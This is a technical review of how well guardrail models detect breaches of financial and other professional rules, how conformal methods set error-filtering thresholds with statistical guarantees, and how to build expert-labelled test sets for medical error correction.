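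Most guardrail models are language models with extra training. The developer writes a list of prohibited categories, such as violence or hate speech, and collects labelled examples of each. The model reads the list and a conversation, and learns to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and often to name the category. Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, train a guardrail for Chinese financial regulation this way. Their loss for checking a chatbot's response is

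L = −Σ log p(aₜ | a₁…aₜ₋₁, r, q, D)

where a is the correct label written out as tokens, r is the response, q is the user's question and D is the list of categories. Because D is part of the input, a user can edit it. A bank that wants to stop share recommendations adds a category with a short description to the prompt, and retrains nothing.

However, this loss does not force a model to use the list D. If D hardly changes during training, the model can achieve a low loss by learning only what the labelled examples look like. Adding a category to D may then have little effect.

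### Bloomberg's test in financial services

Gehrmann and colleagues wrote a list of risks for investment managers, brokers and their technology suppliers. Some categories resemble those of general guardrails. These include offensive language, personal information and "social media headline risk", which covers violence, weapons, drugs and similar topics that could embarrass a firm. Other categories are specific to finance. "Financial services impartiality" covers recommendations, price forecasts and suggestions of a broker or trading partner. "Financial services misconduct" covers market manipulation, bribery and the use of non-public information.

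The test data came from four red-teaming events, in which people with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance tried to make question-answering systems produce unacceptable output. The events produced 10,400 queries and 7,340 outputs. Most were labelled by a majority vote of at least three trained annotators, and two subject experts labelled another 2,337. About 57% of the queries and 11% of the outputs were breaches. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that a guardrail should never flag.

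The team ran four guardrails on this data, first with their default prompts and then with the missing financial categories added.

| Guardrail and prompt | Recall, queries | Recall, outputs | Precision, outputs | Ordinary queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, default | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard, extended | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, default | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.2% |
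| Llama Guard 3, extended | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 5.2% |
| AEGIS, default | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.5% |
| AEGIS, extended | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, default | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma, extended | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 32.8% |

The output columns matter most for post-hoc correction, and they show that the default guardrails caught between 1% and 12% of breaches. This is partly by design, since their lists don't mention most of these risks. The outputs may also have been unusually hard to classify, because the systems' built-in guardrails had already blocked some responses. The extended prompts are the fairer test, but they barely changed the results for three of the four guardrails.

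ShieldGemma did respond, and its recall on impartiality queries, such as whether to buy a particular fund today, rose from 0.00 to 0.73. But it also flagged 213 of the 649 ordinary queries (33%). Its precision and recall imply that it flagged only about 12% of the harmless queries from the red-teaming events, many of which were off topic or part of an attack. It seems to have learned to flag queries for being about finance more than for asking for advice.

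Suppose 1% of a bank's queries are breaches. Out of 10,000 queries, the extended ShieldGemma would catch 35 of the 100 breaches and flag about 3,250 harmless queries. Only about one flag in a hundred would be correct, which is too few for a compliance team to work with.

### Why the same category name does not carry over

The guardrails also performed poorly on a category they were meant to cover. The table compares the F1 scores developers reported on their own test sets with the scores on headline risk, where a guardrail had to identify the correct category.

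| Guardrail | F1 on its own test set | F1 on headline risk | Share of headline-risk queries flagged for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 26% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.83 | 0.55 | 40% |
| AEGIS | 0.76 | 0.58 | 46% |

The three guardrails rank in the reverse order of their developers' own scores, so a buyer relying on those scores would have chosen the worst one. Some of the drop in F1 occurs because F1 falls when breaches are rare, and only about one query in ten belonged to this category. The last column, which isn't affected by how rare breaches are, shows that every guardrail missed more than half of the queries in this category.

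Gehrmann and colleagues accept that their definition differs from the developers' but argue that this can't explain most of the drop, since the guardrails missed simple cases. Their example is less convincing than they suggest, and the difference in definitions could explain a good deal of the drop. Neither version of Llama Guard flagged a question about where to buy a gun for self-defence at a mall. A general guardrail may sensibly allow that question, even though a bank would not want its assistant to answer it.

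Advice shows the problem more clearly. Llama Guard 3 uses a list of categories from the industry group MLCommons, and the team matched its specialised advice category to impartiality. But MLCommons' related benchmark accepts such advice if it comes with a disclaimer, whereas a broker may break the rules just by making the recommendation. Llama Guard 3 caught 32% of the impartiality queries by default and 35% after the team spelled out the financial rule, so it was apparently still applying the original definition of the category.

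Some breaches are also recognisable only when the reply is read alongside the user's question. A reply that a company "is great at that" is harmless unless the user asked which accounting firm would help them avoid an audit. A guardrail that checks outputs should therefore take the user's question as input too.

### Tests derived from written policies

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the test in *POLY-GUARD* from policy documents, the form a firm's rules usually take. They collected more than 150 policies in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, computer code, cybersecurity and general regulation. They extracted over 1,000 rules from these policies and generated more than 100,000 examples. The domains do not include medicine.

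For finance, they used five documents from bodies including the OECD and FINRA, which oversees US brokers. A language model read each document two pages at a time and listed rules on what a chatbot must not help with. For each rule, it wrote five requests that break it and five that don't, then reworded the harmful ones to sound well-meant.

The instructions told the model to keep only malicious acts, such as money laundering or forging evidence, and to skip routine professional duties. So the finance test leaves out sincere share recommendations, which were a major problem in Bloomberg's data. A high score on the test doesn't show that a guardrail can enforce a ban on advice.

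Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails. The next table shows five of them, with streaming services (YouTube and Spotify) as the example of social media. The finance column for false flags is estimated from the published recall and F1, using F1 = 2d/(1 + d + f), where d is recall and f is the share of safe items flagged. This formula holds when harmful and safe items are equally common.

| Guardrail | F1, streaming | F1, finance | F1, law | Safe items flagged, streaming | Safe items flagged, finance |
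|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.719 | 0.904 | 0.802 | 46% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 0.760 | 0.865 | 0.764 | 42% | 1% |
| GPT-4o used as a guardrail | 0.792 | 0.859 | 0.710 | 24% | under 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.647 | 0.585 | 0.566 | 18% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.556 | 0.646 | 0.622 | 5% | 74% |

GPT-4o performed best of the 19 models on streaming but came third in finance and law, where Granite Guardian 3B led. False flags varied even more between domains. Granite Guardian flagged nearly half the safe streaming posts and hardly any safe finance requests, while Llama Guard 2 did the opposite. In finance and law, both Llama Guards scored below the F1 of 0.667 that a rule flagging everything would get on balanced data.

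These differences come from how the datasets were built as well as from the domain. The safe social media posts are harmful posts with a few words changed, so the two are hard to tell apart. The safe finance requests were written separately, and only the harmful ones were then reworded. A guardrail could score well in finance by detecting the rewording, or badly if the rewording hides the harm. In law, Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of the harmful requests but, by the same estimate, also flagged about 92% of the safe ones.

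Newer versions of Llama Guard weren't reliably better. On examples based on the EU AI Act, its F1 score was 0.13 in the first version, 0.48 in the second, 0.37 in the third (the 8-billion-parameter model) and 0.05 in the fourth. A firm that upgrades its guardrail should repeat its tests.

### Guardrails that read the policy at run time

The scores above are for the models tested in 2025. Several newer guardrails are trained to apply whatever policy the user supplies. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) from the bank Capital One trained one on policy descriptions that vary from example to example, which encourages the model to use them. It judges a user's request against each policy separately and writes out its reasoning only for the policies it rates as difficult. The training reward adds 1.5 points when reasoning corrects a wrong verdict and subtracts 1.25 when reasoning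 makes a right verdict wrong.

AdaGuard had an F1 of 88.2% on policies from 20 categories kept out of training, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B and 79.6% for DynaGuard, two other guardrails of this kind. But Gemma-4-26B, a general model without this training, scored 88.8% and took about half as long. WildGuard scored 77.5% even though its categories are fixed, so a model could answer much of the test without knowing the policy. The policies also came from publicly available safety datasets, which are very different from securities law.

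*LPG* (2026) reports that such guardrails can give the same verdict on an unsafe sample even when the rule it violates is changed, which suggests that they rely on preexisting notions of harm.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The first policy has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules, and is closer to how professional rules work. The third has about 33 rules in an invented framework with unfamiliar terms. The guardrail must name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks. It can read the whole policy at once, or judge one rule at a time with the relevant context already gathered.

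| Share of cases exactly right | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact matching is strict because one misjudged rule among 29 makes the whole case count as wrong. The published disagreement between predicted and true violations implies that GPT-5.5 misjudged only about 4% of rules on both of the first two policies, so its drop in exact matches from 54.0% to 35.3% mostly reflects the larger number of rules. It misjudged more rules under the invented framework, roughly 6% to 9%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B did have difficulty with exceptions, as its error rate rose from about 7% to at least 11%.

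Typical mistakes included treating a claim the chatbot quoted or denied as one it endorsed, and applying an exception because a single phrase matched. Both would matter in finance, where, for example, a chatbot may report an analyst's recommendation without making one itself.

Tests on actual regulations also show progress. Dou and colleagues gave large general models the list of Chinese financial violations and asked them to judge chatbot responses. GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 64.1%, while Llama Guard 3, using its own prompt, scored 28.9%. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) found that advanced general models scored very highly on EU financial regulations. Llama Guard 3 averaged 28.2% across the paper's compliance cases and 19.1% on HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

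High scores on compliance cases need some caution, though, because descriptions of breaches may simply sound worse than descriptions of compliance. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared a detector with simple baselines in 20 areas. On electronic-money rules, the detector scored 0.995, and a model that only measures whether a text sounds positive or negative scored 0.970. On HIPAA, the scores were 0.983 and 0.941. A detector that relies on tone could miss a politely worded breach, such as a share recommendation.

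The newer guardrails narrow the gap but do not close it. None of these studies repeats Bloomberg's test, so it is unclear whether any of the guardrails can catch share recommendations without also flagging ordinary questions about shares.

### Extending a prompt, training on examples or writing fixed rules

A bank can extend a prompt without training data, but it needs labelled breaches from its own system and several hundred ordinary queries to test the change. Without such tests, the damage from ShieldGemma's longer prompt would not have shown up. The 2026 results favour giving the policy to a strong general model over adding categories to a small, older guardrail. They also favour checking rules one at a time if the policy has many exceptions, although this takes more model calls and someone must first link each rule to its exceptions. To check that the guardrail is following the policy,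 the bank can delete a rule from the prompt and rerun the outputs that broke only that rule. If the guardrail still blocks them, it isn't following the policy, and future edits may not work either.

Training on domain examples can give better results but takes far more data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the guardrail model in *ExpGuard* on 56,653 examples, 19,907 of them about finance, medicine or law. Its F1 on responses in those domains was 92.7%, compared with 77.4% for WildGuard. They call the specialised examples critical. That seems right for users' requests, where F1 fell from 93.3% to 85.3% without them, but for responses it fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%. Most of the advantage over WildGuard on responses must therefore have come from something else, perhaps the larger amount of general data. Professionals checked only the financial labels, so the medical and legal scores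 are less certain.

Dou and colleagues used 3,120 regulatory documents and 495,590 training samples to build their guardrail. Training raised its F1 on responses from 22.9% to 85.4%, a strong result because only 31% of the responses were breaches. Its F1 of 90.2% on users' queries is less impressive because 73% of the queries were breaches, so flagging every query would score 84.3%, higher than GPT-5.1's 74.3%.

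They then adapted the guardrail using ten policy documents from new sources and no human-labelled training examples, and its F1 rose from 68.4% to 93.6%. All 100 test queries were breaches, so this means recall rose from 52% to 88%, and a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The method may help a bank keep up with changing rules without labelling new examples, but the bank would have to measure how often it flags acceptable queries.

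Fixed rules need no labelled training examples, but an expert has to turn each rule into conditions that software can test. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies such rules, written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to AI agents that act through software tools. In simulated customer service, the share of episodes with a rule breach fell from 2.0% to 0.0%. The count of breaches uses the guardrail's own rules, which makes the zero less remarkable. One version of the system lowered the share of retail tasks completed by 7.9 percentage points and raised it by about 2.5 points in airline and telecom tasks.

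Fixed rules work well for actions with definite details, such as a trade above a client's limit, but much less well for wording. A filter that blocks "buy" next to a company's name would stop a news summary about a takeover and miss a reply that calls the company's shares "hard to ignore at this price". A bank could reasonably use fixed rules for its assistant's actions and a tested guardrail model for its text.

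## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Every detector and guardrail model needs a threshold, and Cherif's tests showed that a threshold tuned on one dataset can work badly on another. Conformal filtering deletes the claims in an answer that score below a threshold, which it sets to guarantee that all the remaining claims are correct with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method. It works with any language model and any detector, but a poor detector makes it delete much more.

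### Choosing the threshold

The user first picks α, the share of answers that may still contain an error after filtering. For a 90% guarantee, α is 0.1. The user also needs a calibration set of n answers in which someone has labelled every claim right or wrong. The rule then has five steps.

1. The detector scores every claim in the calibration answers. Here a high score means that the claim is probably right. Mohri and Hashimoto got good results with a consistency score, the number of five extra sampled answers that contained the claim.
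2. For each calibration answer, the software finds the lowest threshold that removes all its errors. The filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, so this value is the score of the answer's highest-scoring error. An answer without errors gets the lowest possible value.
3. The software sorts these n values from lowest to highest.
4. It takes the value in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
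5. In each new answer, the filter deletes every claim that scores at or below that value.

Suppose the metformin reply is one of the calibration answers. The detector gives 0.95 to the claim about blood sugar, 0.60 to the wrong claim about an eGFR of 45, and 0.55 to the correct claim about contrast dye. The reply's value in step 2 is 0.60. At that threshold, the filter removes the error but also the correct warning about the dye.

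With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the filter uses the 90th value. The threshold needed to remove every error from a new answer is unknown, but if the new case is like the calibration cases, that threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions before, between or after the 99 sorted values. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the 90th value, so the filter removes every error. The probability of a fully correct result is therefore 90/100.

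The formula also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With eight answers and α = 0.1, the required value is the ninth, which doesn't exist, so the filter would have to delete everything. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine answers, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee depends on the calibration cases and the new case being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one hospital's patient questions meet this condition, but it fails when the threshold is calibrated on exam questions and then used on patient questions.

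Even when the condition holds, 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets as well as many new cases. A hospital has only one calibration set, which may contain unusually easy answers. With 99 calibration answers, the true rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto saw a standard deviation of about 9 points when they calibrated on 25 answers, though some of that variation came from testing on only 25 answers.

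An empty answer also counts as correct. If the filter empties 40 of 100 answers and leaves an error in 10 of the other 60, it meets the 90% target, but 17% of the non-empty answers contain an error.

The average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose a hospital uses one threshold for two specialties and gets these results on 100 new answers.

| | Answers | Fully correct after filtering | Share |
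|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Oncology | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Both | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The guarantee holds overall, but an oncologist who relies on it gets a wrong answer three times in ten. This can happen if the model's wrong answers about oncology are more consistent than its other wrong answers, so they score higher and pass the filter. If oncology later grows to half of all questions, the overall rate of correct answers drops to 82.5%, even if the model and the filter stay the same.

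*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found this problem in biographies written by a language model. After filtering, the biographies were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data. Answers about rare diseases and small jurisdictions are likely to have the same problem.

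### How much of the answer survives

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from about 25% to 80% and removed around half of the claims. For web search questions, it raised that share by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain and removed about 10% of the claims.

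Medical answers lost more of their claims. At a 90% guarantee, Cherian and colleagues kept an average of 24% of the claims with Mohri and Hashimoto's score, and 39% with a better score learned from four different ones. The 90% filter removed nearly all of GPT-3.5's four-sentence reply to a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine.

For such questions, Cherian and colleagues propose guaranteeing a lower probability that the reply contains no errors. Their method sets this probability for each question so that about 70% of the claims survive the filter, and reports it to the reader. For the shingles question it was 63%, and the filter kept almost the whole reply. The reported probabilities matched the observed rates well, but a clinician may not want a reply with more than a one-in-three chance of containing an error.

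Deleting individual claims can also distort the meaning of what remains. If the filter removes "this dose is for adults" and keeps the dose, the remaining claims are all true but could mislead a parent. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples whole answers that meet a calibrated threshold, and reports more useful output than deletion, especially where claims depend on one another.

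### When the calibration data don't match

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when exchangeability fails. The models answered questions with a reference text in the prompt. They set the threshold once with 50 examples from the model under test and once with the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled.

With the GPT-4 answers, the share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, particularly when the target was high. The drop was largest in mathematics. Some scores based on entailment models seemed to keep this share on target with Qwen3-4B, but this meant deleting many more true claims, and the results differed with two other small models.

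The test changed two things besides the model. GPT-4 had answered from memory and people had labelled its claims, whereas the new answers drew on a reference text and GPT-5-nano labelled them. The result shows that calibration data from a different setup can break the guarantee, but not how much a change of model alone would weaken it.

A second test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones, which the paper calls distractors. These simulate the mistakes a model might make when irrelevant or misleading text distracts it. The share of fully correct outputs dropped sharply as the proportion of distractors rose.

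Adding distractors to the calibration set as well restored the target rate, provided there were enough of them. When distractors made up 25% of the test claims but only 10% of the calibration claims, the rate stayed far below the target. Matching the proportions fixed that, but the filter then left many more answers empty. The detector's scores could not separate the false claims from the true ones, so the only safe threshold removed both, and better calibration can't correct this kind of detector failure in a new domain.

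Small technical changes to a model can also make the guarantee less reliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Across eight small models and four datasets, tests with matching settings substantially overstated how reliable the guarantee would be after such a change. A firm that rents its model may not know when the supplier has changed these settings.

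### Flagging errors in medical summaries

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a more practical version of the method to medicine. It uses calibrated thresholds to flag sentences for a clinician, without deleting any. It flags both summary sentences that the patient's record doesn't support and important sentences in the record that the summary left out.

For unsupported sentences, CARE limits the probability that a summary contains at least one that it failed to flag. It flags as few sentences as possible while keeping

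n/(n+1) × (share of calibration summaries with a missed error) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this allows missed errors in up to 9 of the 99 calibration summaries, the same as using the 90th value in conformal filtering.

For omissions, CARE limits the average share of a document's omissions that it fails to flag. This rule guards more strictly against chance, because it requires 95% confidence that the average is within the limit. With a 15% limit, it needs at least 19 calibration documents, because 19 is the smallest n for which 0.85ⁿ is below 0.05.

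Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five kinds of document with a limit of 15%. On average, it missed an unsupported sentence in 6% to 13% of summaries while flagging 8% to 24% of summary sentences. It missed 2% to 10% of omissions. It marked less than 30% of the source text for rereading in consultations and chest X-ray reports, but 62% to 72% in the three kinds of longer document, where it would save a clinician little time.

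The team then used omission thresholds from one dataset on another without recalibrating them. The table shows the average percentage of omissions that CARE missed. Rows are the datasets the thresholds came from, and columns are the datasets they were tested on.

| Threshold from | Consultations | Hospital stays | Chest X-rays | Discharge summaries | Research articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
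| Hospital stays | 7.9 | 10.3 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 10.4 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| Discharge summaries | 9.5 | 15.5 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Research articles | 8.3 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

Of the 20 transfers, 19 stayed within 15%, and the other reached 15.5%. This is encouraging, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. The transfers worked mainly because the thresholds were already conservative, missing at most about 10% on their own datasets. On X-ray reports, every borrowed threshold missed far fewer omissions than the local one, which suggests that the borrowed thresholds marked more text than necessary. Bedi and colleagues warn that transferred thresholds are inefficient and recommend recalibrating.

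The measure also counts missing one omission out of ten as only a tenth of a failure. In the three kinds of longer document, CARE left at least one omission unmarked in 56% to 94% of cases.

These transfers did not cover unsupported sentences, which were tested with a change of document length instead. When calibrated on short discharge summaries and tested on long ones, CARE missed an error in 17.5% of the long summaries. A longer document has more sentences that could be wrong, so a threshold that suits short documents is often too lax for long ones. When calibrated on long documents and tested on short ones, CARE stayed within the limit on all five datasets.

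Two other results show that meeting the guarantee does not ensure useful error detection. When Bedi and colleagues used the small model Qwen3.5-4B to score the summaries of consultations and hospital stays, CARE caught every unsupported sentence only because it flagged every sentence. The guarantee also covers only errors as defined by the calibration labels, which came from GPT-5. On 15 consultations, CARE missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's judgement and 21.0% by another's.

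It is also unclear how much the flags improve the final summary. Three clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed 75 summaries. They found 60% of omissions themselves when they could see CARE's flags and 50% when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The headline figure of 79% also counts omissions that CARE flagged but the clinician did not highlight. The clinicians' edits reduced omissions by about the same amount with and without the flags, according to an automatic check.

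Even so, local calibration worked better than the usual threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, detectors missed an error in more than 15% of summaries in five of seven tests, and in another the detector met the limit only by flagging 58% of sentences. With calibration, detectors missed an error in between 6% and 16% of summaries.

### Reweighting calibration cases

Several methods try to keep some form of guarantee when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new domain. They train a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones, and use its output to estimate how much more common each kind of question is in the new domain. They then set the threshold using the total weight of the sorted cases rather than their number.

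In the two-specialty hospital, suppose that 80 of 100 calibration cases come from general medicine and 20 from oncology, and that a new clinic sees equal numbers of each. The general cases get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the oncology cases 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each group now has half the total weight. This has a price, which Lin and colleagues measure by the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

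Here the number is 64, so the 100 cases give about as much information as 64 well-matched ones. If the clinic saw only oncology patients, the number would be 20. The method adds a safety margin that grows as this number shrinks.

Reweighting needs a batch of questions from the new domain, but no answers or labels for them. It assumes that similar questions produce similar scores and errors in both domains. This assumption can fail, as it did when the FDA switched from creatinine to eGFR in its metformin guidance. Patients' questions about the drug looked the same before and after, but some correct answers became wrong, and reweighting the old questions cannot reveal this change.

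Lin and colleagues tested the method on 272 pairs of subjects in a multiple-choice benchmark, using 16 open models. In this test, the method keeps a set of answer options that should include the right one 90% of the time. Without reweighting, every model fell below 90% on some pairs, and several did so on more than half. Reweighting raised the median rate for every model, mostly by improving the worst cases, and the sets grew only modestly. Some pairs still fell below 90%, and the team says open-ended text will need new scores and tests.

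### Adapting to subgroups

If the groups are known in advance, the simplest solution is a separate threshold for each. A hospital with 99 labelled oncology answers can use the 90th value among them and get a 90% guarantee for oncology. Cherian and colleagues' more flexible version covers many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as a medical area and a data source. Both approaches need enough labelled cases in every group, and neither gives a guarantee for a group nobody defined. No method can guarantee 90% for every possible kind of question without strong assumptions about the data.

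Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, deal with a mix of groups that changes after calibration. A classifier estimates the share λₖ of new cases that belong to each group k. Applied to filtering, their rule picks the lowest threshold q for which

Σ λₖ · mₖ(q)/(nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where nₖ is the number of calibration cases in group k and mₖ(q) is the number of those whose errors q removes. This restores the overall rate when oncology grows from a fifth of cases to a half, but it doesn't promise 90% within oncology. It assumes that the new cases come from the same groups as the calibration cases, and that the classifier estimates their shares correctly on average. A hospital that opens a new specialty breaks the first assumption.

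Another version needs no group labels and relies on the calibration cases most similar to each new question, but it has no proof that it works. Wang and colleagues tried it on hallucination detection with changing mixtures of trivia and school arithmetic, and it kept recall much closer to the target than a single threshold did. Trivia and arithmetic are very easy to tell apart, though, so the result may not carry over to groups that are more alike, as two medical specialties might be.

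A corrector can also abstain on unfamiliar cases. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which translates instructions into formal logic, measures how far each instruction is from its nearest neighbours in a reference set and passes unusual ones to a person. This assumes that the filter detects any significant shift, so it would also miss cases where the question looks familiar but the rule for answering it has changed.

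### Learning from feedback in use

The remaining approach adjusts the threshold while the system runs. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a system that replaces a whole answer with "I don't know" when the answer's score is too low. If the system gives an answer, the user marks it right or wrong, and an algorithm changes the odds of using each of 1,000 possible thresholds next time. One mark gives information about many thresholds, because every threshold below the answer's score would have let the same answer through.

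This method doesn't need exchangeability. Its guarantee holds even if someone chooses the questions to cause errors, but it applies only over a long run. The main term in the bound on excess errors per question is

4 × √(ln H / T)

where H is the number of thresholds and T the number of questions so far. After 1,000 questions this is 0.33, which is too loose to mean anything, and after 60,000 it is 0.04. Actual performance is usually better than the bound, but in a simulated conversation with a 10% target, the error rate took 15,000 questions to come down to about 11%.

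Here too, the error rate on each dataset can differ from the average. In mixed streams of 60,000 questions with a target error rate of 10%, the error rate was 16% to 21% on the harder dataset and 5% to 7% on the easier one. When the harder questions made up 80% of the stream, the overall rate was 11% to 14%. When the questions changed from general to medical exam questions, the error rate stayed close to the target, but the system refused to answer more often.

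The method also depends on accurate feedback. In these experiments on question datasets, a language model that could see the correct answer provided it. A patient who asks about metformin can't judge whether the eGFR limit is right, and may give a thumbs up to a confidently worded mistake. The method is better suited to a service where professionals already check many outputs and early errors do little harm.

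### When local labels are simpler

For a single new setting, labelling about 100 local answers is often the easiest option. It gives an average guarantee for that setting without assuming anything about how the old and new domains are related. Reweighting needs no new labels, but a hospital can only find out whether it has worked by checking some local answers against the truth, and it could use those labelled answers to set the threshold directly.

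Labelling the claims is manageable if each answer is short. A hundred answers with eight claims each require 800 judgements, though the judges need the right expertise (see the next section). With CARE, the computing for calibration on 100 documents, including labels from GPT-5, cost between $0.58 for X-ray reports and $114 for long discharge summaries, and clinicians' time would cost much more.

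The other methods make more sense when labels are very scarce, when an organisation serves dozens of fields, or when the mix of cases changes every week. A specialty with only 20 labelled answers can still set its own 90% threshold at the 19th value, but the true rate would vary by about 6 points between calibration sets. Borrowing weighted cases from a related specialty might then be worth the extra assumption.

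Local labels also go out of date. The hospital should draw the calibration cases at random from current use, keep the model's settings fixed, and label a fresh sample after any change to the model, the documents it summarises or the clinical rules it must follow.

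## Building a test for a professional domain

A hospital or law firm can't use the same labelled cases to set a corrector's threshold and to measure how well the corrector works, because the threshold was fitted to those cases. It needs a second set that played no part in building or tuning the corrector. It can build and use this test set in eight steps.

1. Define the use and the errors that matter in it.
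2. Fix the authoritative source and its edition.
3. Collect natural outputs, including many with no error.
4. Have experts label them.
5. Score detection, location, repair and preservation separately.
6. Hold out whole sources or specialties.
7. Repeat the runs.
8. Report the results for each group.

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) is a public test that illustrates many of these steps. It contains 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one error. A system must determine whether each text has an error, identify the sentence that contains it, and write a corrected sentence.

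### Defining the use and its errors

Suppose a hospital wants to correct a chatbot's answers to patients about diabetes drugs. It should first write down who will read the answers, how they might act on them, and which mistakes could hurt them. The list of mistakes should include a wrong eGFR limit for metformin and a missing warning about contrast dye. Each type of error needs a severity rating, since otherwise a misspelt drug name counts as much as a dangerous dose.

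MEDEC has five error types: errors in diagnosis, the next step in management, treatment, drug therapy and the causal organism. Ben Abacha and colleagues based them on the most common kinds of question in medical board exams. That is a reasonable way to cover medical knowledge, but a chatbot may make other kinds of mistakes, and none of the five types covers a missing warning.

*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the list to ten types, adding laboratory values, physiology, histology, anatomy and epidemiology, and built test sets in English, Arabic and Chinese. More types help only if the labellers can tell them apart. A review found wrong labels on 7.5% of the English test items, and about 60% of these confused management with treatment. The hospital could merge two such types if it would respond to both the same way.

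A good score on another kind of safety test can't replace this one. *MEDIC* (Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that models tuned to refuse harmful requests often failed to audit clinical notes reliably.

### Fixing the source and its edition

For the metformin question, the hospital might choose the FDA's current labelling as its authority. It should record the date of the edition, state which source takes precedence when two conflict, and decide how to label a claim that no source covers. It should also record the passage that supports each label, so that when the FDA changes a rule, the hospital can find the affected labels without rechecking them all.

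Some published tests contain outdated or wrong reference answers. When clinicians reviewed the Arabic part of MedErrBench, they found problems in about 12% of the data, including outdated procedures and clinically inappropriate corrections. A corrector that followed current practice would lose marks on such items.

The effect of a poor reference answer is harder to predict when the grader is a language model. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) note in *Medmarks* that some new models can correct poor reference answers, which they call both a benefit and an issue. Two graders could then mark the same answer differently because one follows the reference and the other corrects it.

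### Natural outputs and inserted errors

The core of the test should be a random sample of what the chatbot writes in normal use. Only such a sample shows how common errors are and what they look like. Most of the answers may be correct, and the hospital should keep those in to measure how much correction damages them.

MEDEC uses inserted errors instead. Annotators made 3,360 of its texts from multiple-choice exam questions by writing either the right or a wrong answer into the patient's story. The other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems at the University of Washington. Medical students altered 244 of these by replacing a term with a similar but wrong one that had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

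Inserted errors have one great advantage, which is that the test's builders know where each error is and what the text should say. However, they leave several things untested:

- **Omissions and additions.** Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, note that the public sets of paired notes contain only substitutions. A corrector could do well on them and never notice a missing warning or an invented extra diagnosis.
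- **Consistent errors.** An altered hospital note contradicts itself, so a corrector can find the error by comparing sentences. Strong models' own mistakes tend to be consistent, so this method would often miss them.
- **Several errors at once.** With at most one error per note, the test can't show whether a corrector stops after the first repair, or whether it can fix both a wrong diagnosis and the treatment that followed from it. MEDEC's standard prompt even states that the text is correct or contains one error, which nobody can promise in practice.
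- **Realistic error rates.** Errors appear in 51% of MEDEC's test notes. A detector that flags freely looks much better there than it would where 5% of notes are wrong.

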